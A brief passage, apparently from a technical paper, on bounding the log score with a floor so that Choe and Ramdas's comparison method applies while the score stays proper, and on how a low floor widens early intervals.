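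Choe and Ramdas's main method needs scores with a fixed upper limit, which the log score lacks. They suggest cutting the log score off at a small probability, but note that this makes it improper. The floor described earlier limits the score and keeps it proper. A very low floor widens the intervals, particularly in the early runs when few harmful outcomes have occurred, because the method has to allow for score differences as large as the limit.
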